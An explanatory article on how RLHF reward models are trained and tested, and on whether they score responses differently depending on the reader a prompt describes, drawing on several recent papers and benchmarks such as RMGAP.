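# Do reward models notice whether a response suits its reader and keeps to its instructions?

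## How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. It learns to do this from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a mark on the answer somebody preferred. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers use the reward model's scores to train it further to give the kind of answers people like. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

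The right ranking of two answers can depend on who is asking. Suppose the question is why high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke. One answer explains that blood pushes on the inside of the tubes that carry it, that years of pushing too hard leave the tubes stiff, weak or clogged, and that when a tube in the brain bursts or gets blocked, part of the brain stops working. Another explains that chronic hypertension causes lipohyalinosis and microaneurysms in the small penetrating arteries and speeds up atherosclerosis in the large ones, which raises the risk of both infarction and deep haemorrhage. Both are correct, but the plain answer is clearly better for an 11-year-old and close to useless for a neurologist, who is better served by the technical one.

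Audience fit is how well a response suits the knowledge, reading skill and purpose of its intended reader. Mathematically, a score learned from preferences can track audience fit, but it takes experiments to find out whether the reward models people use do so. A separate concern is that a preference, which is only somebody's choice between two answers, may not be good evidence that the reader was well served.

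### Collecting the pairs and fitting the scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, is still a good guide to how preference data is collected. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers dropped ties. Other teams show two responses at a time and ask for a rating on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but most then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

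The winner goes into the dataset as "chosen" and the loser as "rejected". Lambert warns that "chosen" does not mean correct. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, and the label records only that one looked better than the other. The two stroke answers don't differ in correctness, so the label reflects fit, length, tone or whatever else influenced the person choosing.

The reward model itself usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Engineers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. The prompt and the response go in together as one sequence. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

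P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the plain stroke answer scores 2.0 under the child's prompt and the technical one scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a labeler picks the plain answer is about 0.82, or odds of roughly 4.5 to 1. Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the labels:

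loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each training step adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, which means widening the score gap in favour of the chosen answers. The size of the push on a pair's gap is one minus the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better. The push is 0.82 when the rejected answer scores 1.5 higher and 0.18 when the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher.

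The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score under a prompt doesn't change that gap, so training alone doesn't make a score of 2 under the child's prompt comparable to a score of 1 under the neurologist's prompt. To judge audience fit, we can compare the gap between the same two answers under both prompts. It should be positive under one and negative under the other.

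The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that the probability depends only on the difference in scores, and that labelers' individual habits have no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice. The single number is a problem here because an answer can be accurate and still wrong for its reader, and the score has to blend the two. Labelers' habits matter too. Suppose the prompt names no reader and 60% of labelers choose the plain stroke answer. The loss is then lowest when that answer scores about 0.41 higher than the other, the logarithm of 60/40, whether the remaining 40% were careless or were picturing a different reader.

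### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty when the language model moves far from its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want and optimising heavily for it exposes its flaws. In best-of-N selection, which involves no further training, the language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

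Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It starts from a piece of algebra. For any reward and any strength of penalty β, the best possible language model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ p(y given x) / p_start(y given x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

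where p is the probability under the trained model and p_start under the starting one. The prompt-only term is identical for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the gap. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and developers can train the language model on the pairs directly. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward, an implicit one. Anything that the pairs fail to teach a reward model about readers, they will have trouble teaching by this route as well.

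### Rewards that don't come from a trained scorer

A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt in which the judge's task is to pick the response that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. An 11-year-old reader, however, may want less depth and detail.

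A verifier is a program that checks a requirement exactly, such as whether a sum is right, code passes its tests, or a response stays under 100 words. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends verifiers wherever a task allows one. They return the same result every time, take almost no compute, and are harder to game than a learned score, which is a flawed approximation. But the guide acknowledges that they mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness.

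So developers mix the two. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, alongside a pairwise reward model for tasks that can't be verified. The reward model compares each response with a fixed reference answer and outputs the likelihood that the response wins. In this setup, a rule-based checker can test whether a response meets a word limit, but the reward model has to assess whether it suits a child.

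A checklist, or rubric, is a list of separate criteria for judging responses to one prompt. A person or program grades each criterion on its own, and a rule combines the grades into a score. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge instruction following, uses the simplest rule, in which the score is the share of criteria that the response meets. For the child's stroke question, a checklist might require that the answer stay under 100 words, say what a stroke is, explain any medical terms it uses and suit an 11-year-old. The technical answer meets only the word limit and scores 0.25, while the plain one meets all four criteria and scores 1.

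Oddly, though, equal weights give the same score, 0.75, to a perfectly pitched answer of 110 words and to an 80-word answer that meets every criterion except suiting a child. Some rubrics therefore give the criteria different weights or, in an example Lambert gives, tag each one as a "hard rule" or a "principle" to mark its priority.

### Constraints a program can check, and constraints that need judgement

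An instruction constraint is any requirement in the prompt on the form, content, style or setting of the response. Wen and colleagues sort constraints into seven categories: numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation and action. A more useful distinction here is whether a program can check the constraint. A program can easily check "Under 100 words" or "Answer without the letter u". The second example comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models that uses small verifier functions to separate responses that obey such instructions from those that don't.

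If a user asks, "Write this for a worried parent", a person or a model has to judge whether the answer calms the parent without hiding the danger. A program could search for the word "worried" or a telephone number, but neither would show whether the answer had done that. A program can partly check reading level, because a formula can estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences, but the estimate is not quite what the user asked for.

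A prompt may also state who the answer is for or leave that to inference. "Explain it to an 11-year-old" states the audience. "I have to do a poster about my grandad's stroke for Year 6" implies nearly the same audience without giving an age. "Why does high blood pressure cause strokes?" implies almost nothing about the reader, so a plain and a technical answer might each be right. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treat it as normal for a prompt to specify only part of what the user wants, which leaves the person comparing two answers to guess the rest. They observe that the preferred answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the preferred answer to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor.

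They also derive a bound that separates two ways of going wrong. Take the gap between two answers for the true reader, and compare it with the gap that the reward model produces for the reader it has effectively assumed. The error is at most the sum of these parts:

- the error that the reward model would make even if it had the true reader as input
- the difference between its gap for the true reader and its gap for the assumed one

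As an invented example, suppose the plain answer about stroke should score 1.5 points below the technical one because the reader is a neurologist, a gap of −1.5. With "neurologist" in the prompt, the reward model gives a gap of −1.0. Without it, the model gives +1.2, which would suit a layperson. That is an error of 2.7, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect scoring and 2.2 from assuming the wrong reader. Stating the audience in the prompt should remove the larger part, which makes for a fairer test of a reward model because a failure can't be blamed on an ambiguous question.

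### Why the score can depend on the reader, and when it will

In principle, a reward model can take the reader into account when the prompt names one, because the prompt x is an input to r(x, A). The model can give the plain answer the higher score when x contains "11-year-old" and the lower score when x contains "neurologist". Whether it learns to do so depends on the pairs in its training data and on the people who labelled them.

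Lambert describes an easy way to build pairs that teach a constraint. A developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition, and stores both poems under the full prompt with the first marked as "chosen". The same method would work with a condition such as "for an 11-year-old". Its weakness is that each pair of answers appears under only one prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the loss can then fall even if the network doesn't use the prompt.

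Pitis and colleagues built a dataset on which a reward model can't do well by ignoring the context. It has more than 20,000 paired examples in which the same two answers appear under two different contexts, with the preference reversed. A network that ignores the context can't get below a loss of 0.69, because any gap between the two answers' scores that lowers the loss in one context raises it at least as much in the other. When the researchers withheld the context, an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters agreed with the labels 51.0% of the time, which is about chance. With the context it agreed 86.7% of the time, and a version they trained further on reversed pairs reached 98.5%.

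That settles the question of principle about as well as an experiment can, but the test was easy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, the process favoured clear-cut cases, and the contexts were one-line criteria, such as considering pineapple pizza's economic impact on the food industry. Judging whether an answer suits an 11-year-old takes more than matching the answer to a sentence that describes it.

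OpenAI told its contract labelers to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that the labelers were not the users and might misread what they wanted. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree. When one of them ranks answers meant for a child, the ranking reflects an educated adult's guess about the child. The labelers also ticked a yes-or-no box for whether each response satisfied the constraint in its instruction, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings, so a broken constraint could lower the score only to the extent that it had led a labeler to rank the response lower.

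### Three measures of a reward model

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the right response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. A model's accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. For example, a reward model that always scores the plain stroke answer higher gets 50% if half the prompts come from neurologists, and 90% if only a tenth do.

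Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the right response gets the highest score of N. Malik and colleagues mostly use one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The test is strict because a single wrong response that outscores the right one fails the whole case. A reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy on such sets of four could have a best-of-4 accuracy between 40% and 80%. It would get 40% if each error fell on a different prompt, and 80% if the errors were concentrated on as few prompts as possible.

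Kendall's tau measures how closely two complete rankings agree, such as a reward model's and a human expert's. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, four answers make six pairs. If five pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

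Wen and colleagues prefer a ranking measure because common training methods generate several responses to a prompt and learn from how good each is relative to the others, so the whole order matters. Best-of-N accuracy doesn't measure the order of the answers below the top one. A reward model that puts the right answer first and the other three in reverse order passes the best-of-4 test, but its tau is 0.

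Tau is hard to get a feel for, but without ties it converts into something more familiar:

share of pairs in the right order = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.2 means 60%, not far above guessing. Checklist scores produce ties, since two responses may each meet three of four criteria. Wen and colleagues report tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties, so this conversion to percentages is only approximate for their figures.

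## Reward scores that depend on the answer and not on the prompt

To see how well a reward model can do without using the prompt, imagine a scorer whose only input is the answer. Its training data holds 100 pairs about strokes, each with one plain and one technical answer, and labelers preferred the technical answer in 90 of them, whatever audience the prompt named. If the scorer gives technical answers a lead of g over plain ones, its average loss is

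loss = −0.9 log sigmoid(g) − 0.1 log sigmoid(−g)

This is lowest where sigmoid(g) = 0.9, or g = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. There, each of the 90 ordinary pairs pushes the gap up by 0.1 and each of the 10 exceptions pushes it down by 0.9, so the pushes cancel. The scorer reaches 90% pairwise accuracy without access to any prompts.

| Share of pairs the technical answer wins | Best gap for an answer-only scorer | Accuracy | Loss |
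|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Now suppose the 10 exceptions are exactly the prompts that mention a child. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but accuracy on those prompts is zero. Learning to use the prompt would now reduce the loss, but only modestly, because ignoring the prompt has already cut it from 0.69 to 0.33 and using the prompt perfectly could remove only the remaining 0.33.

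If half the pairs have the opposite preference because the audience is different, a scorer that judges only the answer can't beat 50%. The mix of pairs therefore determines whether training rewards attention to the reader and whether a test can detect a lack of it.

Mao and colleagues divide a reward score into a prompt-free reward, which would be the same under any prompt, and a prompt-related reward, which is the rest. To see which part dominates, they took QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced each prompt with randomly drawn ones and recomputed the score gap between the two answers to the original prompt. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

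It is reasonable for some of the score gap between two answers to remain under a random prompt, since a clear answer may deserve a higher score than a muddled one under most prompts. But a random prompt usually makes both answers irrelevant, which ought to shrink the gap. The experiment shows that a reward model can score high on benchmarks even when its gaps come mostly from the answers. It doesn't vary the audience, so it can't show how the model would score answers to a child's prompt.

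### Similar prompts that need different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions, in which the answers alone don't show which one is better. Each item consists of two prompts with similar wording but different right answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory" are each correct for one of the prompts, so which should score higher depends on the prompt.

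The researchers drew items from four datasets, covering question answering, German-to-English translation, summarisation and paraphrase. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to find prompts that were close in wording or topic without being equivalent. They then measured two things:

- response consistency: the share of cases in which, under a given prompt, its own answer outscores the other prompt's answer
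- instruction consistency: the share of cases in which a given answer scores higher under its own prompt than under the other one

Reward models trained from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing would get 50% on both. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%, but they were three of the researchers, voting on 100 items. On ordinary test pairs from the same four datasets, the reward models were 75.6% accurate.

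Instruction consistency is a slightly unfair measure because it compares scores across two prompts, and training alone doesn't make those scores comparable. Response consistency doesn't have this problem, but the result is still poor at 53.6%. A scorer would get that result if it identified the right match in about 7% of cases and chose at random in the rest. The same calculation for people gives 66% instead of 7%.

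Shen and colleagues tried two fixes. One replaces words in the training answers with synonyms, and the other averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%. The models were small by today's standards, so these percentages are outdated, but the gap between 75.6% and 53.6% still shows that ordinary accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the prompt.

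### Splitting the score into two parts

Averaging the score gap between two answers over many prompts is one way to estimate how much of the gap doesn't depend on the prompt, but a single extreme prompt can distort the average. Suppose a technical answer about stroke scores 6 points higher than a plain one under a neurologist's prompt, but 1 point lower under each of three other prompts. The average gap is 0.75 points in favour of the technical answer, even though the plain answer scores higher under three of the four prompts.

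Mao and colleagues instead look for a single shift that, subtracted from the gap under every prompt, leaves an average predicted probability of one half:

average over prompts of sigmoid(gap under that prompt − prompt-free gap) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two answers. The left-hand side of the equation falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so a program can solve for the gap by binary search, without a second reward model. In the example, with all four prompts equally likely, the gap is about −0.31, which slightly favours the plain answer.

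They use the result to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, the algorithm computes the prompt-free gap for every pair in a batch and splits the pairs into small-gap and large-gap groups. It updates the reward model on the small-gap pairs and returns the others to the pool for a limited number of later tries. In the 90% example, a scorer that ignored the prompt would have a prompt-free gap of 2.2 on the ordinary pairs and −2.2 on the exceptions. Training would therefore concentrate on the exceptions, where favouring the technical answer is wrong.

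To test this, the researchers built a dataset in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model with 1 billion parameters quickly learned to favour longer answers, and its prompt-free gap rose on the pairs where the longer answer was preferred and fell on the others. With the reweighting, its average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

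Their other artificial dataset is closer to the question of audience because it includes a style instruction. The researchers took existing pairs of answers and added a sentence to the prompt. They requested the shortest possible response where people had preferred the longer answer, and the longest possible where people had preferred the shorter one. They then reversed the labels on these pairs and mixed them with unaltered ones.

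Ordinary training on the mixture lowered RewardBench accuracy to 46.4%, from 52.0% with the unaltered data alone, because the model had learned to favor the answers that people originally rejected, whatever the prompt. Reweighting brought accuracy back to 51.6%. Adding pairs with reversed preferences can therefore make a reward model less accurate if it learns to associate the reversal with the answers instead of the instruction. RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure how often the reweighted model obeyed a new instruction about length, which matters more here.

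At a larger scale, on ordinary preference data, the method raised average RewardBench accuracy from 63% to 72% for a model built on Llama 3 8B, and from 55% to 64% for one built on Mistral 7B. On the Chat Hard category, the Llama-based model improved from 39% to 46%, which is still worse than guessing. I think these gains are evidence of better generalisation to unfamiliar prompts, but they don't show that the models notice whether a response suits its reader.

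### Pairs in which the preference reverses

Pitis and colleagues built reversed pairs in which only the user's wishes differ, whereas the prompts in Contrast Instructions differ in topic. Their opening example is the question of why the sky is blue. An answer that begins with light from the sun better fits the instruction "Be scientific", while one that begins with a flashlight better fits "Explain like I'm five".

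The one-line criteria in these pairs were an easy test, but the researchers also tried scenarios, system prompts and user profiles, which are closer to how people mention an audience. A scenario describes who is asking and why, such as a high school student writing an essay for a nutrition class. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer puts before the conversation. A user profile describes one person and applies to every question.

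| Context | Existing reward model | After training on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One-line criterion | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Scenario | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| System prompt | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| User profile | 70.7% | 80.3% |

Accuracy is lower when the scorer has to infer from the context what the answer should be like. For example, "for an 11-year-old" implies short sentences and familiar words without mentioning either. Training on reversed pairs helped in every row, including the one for system prompts, which came from another team's dataset. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preferences for the user profiles, so that row measures agreement with a language model's predictions of what each person would like.

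A harsher experiment used 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Pitis and colleagues added a context saying that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A reward model that followed this context would disagree with most of the human votes. The existing reward model agreed with 77.6% of the votes without the context and still agreed with 64.8% with it. After training on reversed pairs, the latter figure was 51.8%.

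The context probably moved the scores, but not far enough to flip the order in the Chatbot Arena pairs, where one answer often has a large lead for other reasons. In the reversed pairs, both answers are about equally good apart from the criterion, so a small prompt-related gap is enough to flip the order. The same thing could happen with audiences. If the technical stroke answer has a prompt-free lead of 2.2 and adding "for an 11-year-old" reduces that lead by 1.5, the reward model has responded to the stated audience but still ranks the technical answer first by 0.7.

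Prompts that don't name a reader bring in another source of error, because the scorer must also allow for several possible readers. Pitis and colleagues extend their bound to this case. The error in the gap between two answers is at most the sum of:

- the scoring error for each possible reader, weighted by how likely that reader is
- the error in each reader's estimated likelihood, weighted by the size of the gap that the model predicts for that reader

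Suppose 70% of the people who ask about strokes are laypeople, for whom the plain answer should score 1.5 higher than the other answer, and 30% are neurologists, for whom it should score 1.5 lower. The correct average gap is 0.6. A reward model that weights the two groups equally, with gaps of 1.2 for laypeople and −1.0 for neurologists, gives an average of 0.1, which is off by 0.5. The bound on this error is 0.8, of which 0.36 comes from scoring errors and 0.44 from using the wrong split between the groups.

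Better information about the user reduces the errors that come from misjudging the user. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each user from that user's past choices, then gave the profile to their trained reward model. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, and 76.2% with one based on 32. It was 80.3% with the user's true profile.

### Length, format and the exceptions that models memorise

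The best-known preference that doesn't depend on the prompt is for length. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how reward models handle pairs that go against it. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, with each pair included in 20 runs and left out of five. For every pair, they compared the average predicted probability of the right choice between the runs that included the pair and the runs that didn't. A large difference means the model had to memorise the pair, because it couldn't predict the label from the rest of the data.

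On unseen pairs, the models tended to score longer and more complex answers higher, even where length or complexity was inappropriate. When the preferred answer was the simpler one, they tended to rank the pair correctly only after training on it. In one of the two datasets, some of the heavily memorised pairs had very short preferred answers, sometimes a single word.

In the 90% example, a large network can learn that technical answers usually win and memorise the 10 exceptions. This moves its training accuracy towards 100% without it learning any rule about children. When a child sends a new prompt, the network has no memorised label for it, so it scores the technical answer higher. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations and don't identify the mechanism inside the network.

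They also found a large drop in accuracy on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Education may not be the cause, though it would matter a great deal for audience fit if it were. Nearly all of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference between them and other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The reward models may have picked up on something particular to that wave instead.

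### When style is noise and when it is the request

A natural remedy is to make reward models insensitive to style. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test 26 reward models for this. They add noise to prompts, such as typing errors and stray web links, and rewrite answers with synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting or another language. They measure how far each model's confidence in the preferred answer falls. On chat questions, translation lowered confidence significantly in 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms in 20.

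Zang and colleagues call stability under these changes "suitability", which is nearly the opposite of suitability for a reader. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are synonyms, but an 11-year-old needs the first. A reward model could still pass the audit and score plain words higher when a child is asking, because the audit's definition allows both answers in a pair to change together, and restyling both needn't alter which is better.

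The conflict is sharper in their follow-up experiment, which uses GPT-5 to compare language models trained with different reward models. GPT-5 is told to assess logic, accuracy and depth, and to ignore style, tone, formatting, language and length. This makes sense for checking whether training damaged the content. On the stroke question, though, GPT-5 would have to ignore everything that makes the plain answer better for a child, while still crediting the technical answer for its depth.

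Some corrections change the training instead. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite answers without changing their meaning and track how much the score gap moves, or whether the preference flips. They give less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs that are very sensitive to the rewriting, and report consistently more robust preference modelling. This method could weaken audience fit if the rewrites change how well an answer suits its reader. If a rewrite replaces plain words with technical ones in an answer to a child, the score should change, and reducing that pair's weight would make the model learn less from a useful example.

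A correction should remove only the style nobody asked for. The decomposition by Mao and colleagues has the right form because it counts a preference as prompt-free only if it persists across prompts. A preference for short words that appears with children's prompts and disappears with neurologists' prompts would mostly count as prompt-related. But this requires both kinds of prompt in the data. If hardly any prompts mention a child, the method has little basis for separating a general preference for technical language from the needs of the readers in the data.

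Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tie the reward to the prompt more directly. They reason that if an answer fulfils the prompt, a program should be able to infer the prompt from the answer. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of any one answer. Quirks such as padding or flattery vary among the four answers and tend to average out, while what the answers share is more likely to reflect the request.

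The decoder's prediction error, s, then enters the reward model's loss with a weight k:

loss = −log sigmoid[(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)]

When the chosen answer has the smaller error, the added term is negative and training pushes harder to widen the score gap, while it pushes less hard if the rejected answer has the smaller error. Pairs in which people chose the answer that better reflects the prompt therefore count for more.

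With this change, RewardBench accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues also lengthened answers, then shortened the long versions while keeping the content. An ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time, while the new one did so 48.0% of the time, close to an even split. Given two long answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted, the ordinary model scored the on-topic answer higher 50.0% of the time and the new one 64.2%.

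The method slightly lowered accuracy on safety, from 89.73% to 88.24%. A refusal is often the right response to a harmful request, but the request is hard to reconstruct from the refusal. The researchers reduced the problem by switching off the extra term for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the data.

In theory, this approach separates requested style from unrequested style. Lu and colleagues define an artifact as something independent of the prompt, and plain wording isn't independent of a prompt that says "for an 11-year-old". It is unclear whether the decoder recovers the intended reader or only the topic. On its own, it separated original answers from padded or flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it misses many differences between two answers on the same topic. The main experiments cover unrequested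 length, flattery and topic drift. One could test audience fit by scoring the plain and technical stroke answers under both the child's prompt and the neurologist's, and checking whether the answer favoured by the decoder's error changes with the prompt.

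## A test with four answers written for four different readers

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models rank the same answers differently when the prompt describes a different reader. Each of its 1,097 items pairs four answers to one question with four prompts, and each prompt makes a different answer the right one. Of the 24 model setups tested, the best put the right answer first about half the time.

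### How Zhou and Li built the items

They started with 5,551 prompts from public test sets for chat, writing, reasoning (maths and code) and safety. They chose safety prompts that only sound dangerous, because truly harmful ones would mostly draw near-identical refusals. Filters removed duplicates, non-English text and prompts that already assigned a role, such as those containing "you are". That left 3,371 candidates, of which 1,097 became finished items.

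Each question then got four style profiles. A profile sets one of five levels on each of these scales:

- formality, from casual to highly formal
- conciseness, from terse to verbose
- technicality, from everyday words to dense specialist terms
- objectivity, from highly subjective to strictly factual
- structural coherence, from fragmented to rigorous

The distance between two profiles is the total number of steps between them across all five scales. The maximum is 20, and Zhou and Li set a minimum of 8. Language models from a pool of seven wrote an answer for each profile, with instructions to keep the essential information the same.

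Zhou and Li generated the new prompts after the answers. They showed a language model all four answers, named one as the target, and told it to write a realistic request for which only that answer made sense. The model had to describe a situation, a task or a person, without using style labels such as "formal" or "concise". With two paraphrases of each prompt, there are 12 prompts per item and 13,164 overall.

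Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, graded the answers for quality, variety of style and agreement in content. They also graded how strongly each prompt favoured its intended answer. An item needed an average of at least 7 out of 10 on each measure, and GPT-5.1 settled disagreements. Programs checked the maths and ran the code, and the researchers inspected a random fifth of the items by hand.

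### The armed robbery item

Zhou and Li print one item in full, with four answers explaining what armed robbery is.

| What the user wants | Formality | Conciseness | Technicality | Objectivity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition for documents in a criminal case | Highly formal | Terse | Semi-technical | Strictly objective | Loose |
| An explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop | Casual | Verbose | Layman | Highly subjective | Rigorous |
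| The basics for someone who has never heard of it | Informal | Moderate | Layman | Subjective | Fragmented |
| A detailed legal analysis | Highly formal | Verbose | Layman | Balanced | Rigorous |

The definition for court documents is two sentences long and mentions aggravated assault and battery. The explanation for teenagers is chatty and describes someone walking into a bank and waving a gun around. A reward model that takes the reader into account should score the definition higher under the legal prompt and the explanation higher under the workshop prompt.

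Technicality hardly varies in this item, though. Three of the four answers are at the lowest level, including the one for the user who wants a detailed legal analysis. The court definition and the teenagers' explanation are 4 steps apart on formality, conciseness and objectivity, but only 2 on technicality. A reward model could therefore rank this pair correctly because one prompt calls for something short and formal, even if it cannot tell which words a teenager would understand. The teenagers' explanation and the legal analysis are only 6 steps apart in total, below the stated minimum.

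Writing the prompts after the answers also means that the answer marked as right can miss part of its prompt. The workshop prompt includes a request to cover the potential consequences of the crime. The answer marked as right calls armed robbery "super serious" but doesn't mention any punishment, while the legal analysis mentions lengthy prison sentences. A reward model that ranked the legal analysis first would fail the test, though that ranking would be reasonable given the request.

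### Scores compared with guessing

Each of the four answers is right for one of the four prompts, so a reward that does not depend on the prompt does no better than guessing, which scores 50% on pairwise comparisons and 25% on best-of-four. A score clearly above these must come from using the prompt.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% |
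| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, reward model | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, implicit reward | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Qwen3-235B, judge ranking all four answers | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judge answering yes or no | 66.81% | 43.82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, judge scoring from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

Seven of the eight ordinary reward models had a pairwise accuracy between 62% and 70%, well above the 50% expected by chance. The exception, RM-Mistral-7B, got 50.01%. So most of these models respond to the situation described in the prompt.

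Reward models are still unreliable. Skywork's best-of-four accuracy is what a scorer would get by identifying the right answer for about a third of the prompts and guessing on the rest. When Skywork doesn't rank the right answer first, it scores an average of 1.8 of the other three answers higher, so its errors aren't mostly near misses. The average would be 2 if the right answer were placed at random in one of the lower three positions.

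The two DPO-trained language models in the test did worse, with pairwise accuracies of 55.38% and 54.48% for their implicit rewards. The Tulu reward model, which has the same Llama 3.1 8B base as the better of the two, was about 7 points more accurate. One possible reason is that the implicit reward is a sum over every token, or word fragment, so differences in length can outweigh differences in fit. These figures measure how well DPO-trained models rank other models' answers, not how well they themselves write for a stated reader.

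Skywork's best-of-four accuracy was highest on chat (56.11%) and safety (53.38%), and lower on writing (45.19%) and reasoning (41.96%). Zhou and Li suggest that a mathematical derivation leaves less room for differences in style, which makes the right version harder to pick out. But Qwen3-235B got 48.78% on the same reasoning items, so the differences are at least partly detectable.

### Judge models that were asked about something else

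The comparison with judge models needs some care, because Zhou and Li's instructions to the judges don't mention suitability. They ask the judges to consider whether an answer is relevant to the query, accurate and helpful, and all four answers are supposed to meet those standards. A judge can still count suitability as part of relevance or helpfulness, but it has to do so without being told.

How the score is extracted also matters a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B got 66.81% when the score was its probability of answering "YES" to whether the response was good, and 43.77% when it gave a whole number from 1 to 10. Much of the difference is probably due to ties. The test counts a pair as correct only if the right answer scores strictly higher, so a judge that gives every answer an 8 gets 0%. This is how some judges ended up well below chance, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got 30.00% with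 scores from 1 to 10. That result doesn't mean it preferred the wrong answers.

Ranking all four answers at once avoids ties, and the larger model did better at it. Qwen3-8B scored 57.84% pairwise and Qwen3-235B scored 69.77%, a difference of about 12 points with the same method. Zhou and Li describe the benefit of scale as limited because Qwen3-235B is only 2.96 points better than the best small judge in their comparison, Qwen2.5-7B with yes-or-no scoring, but those two judges differ in method as well as size.

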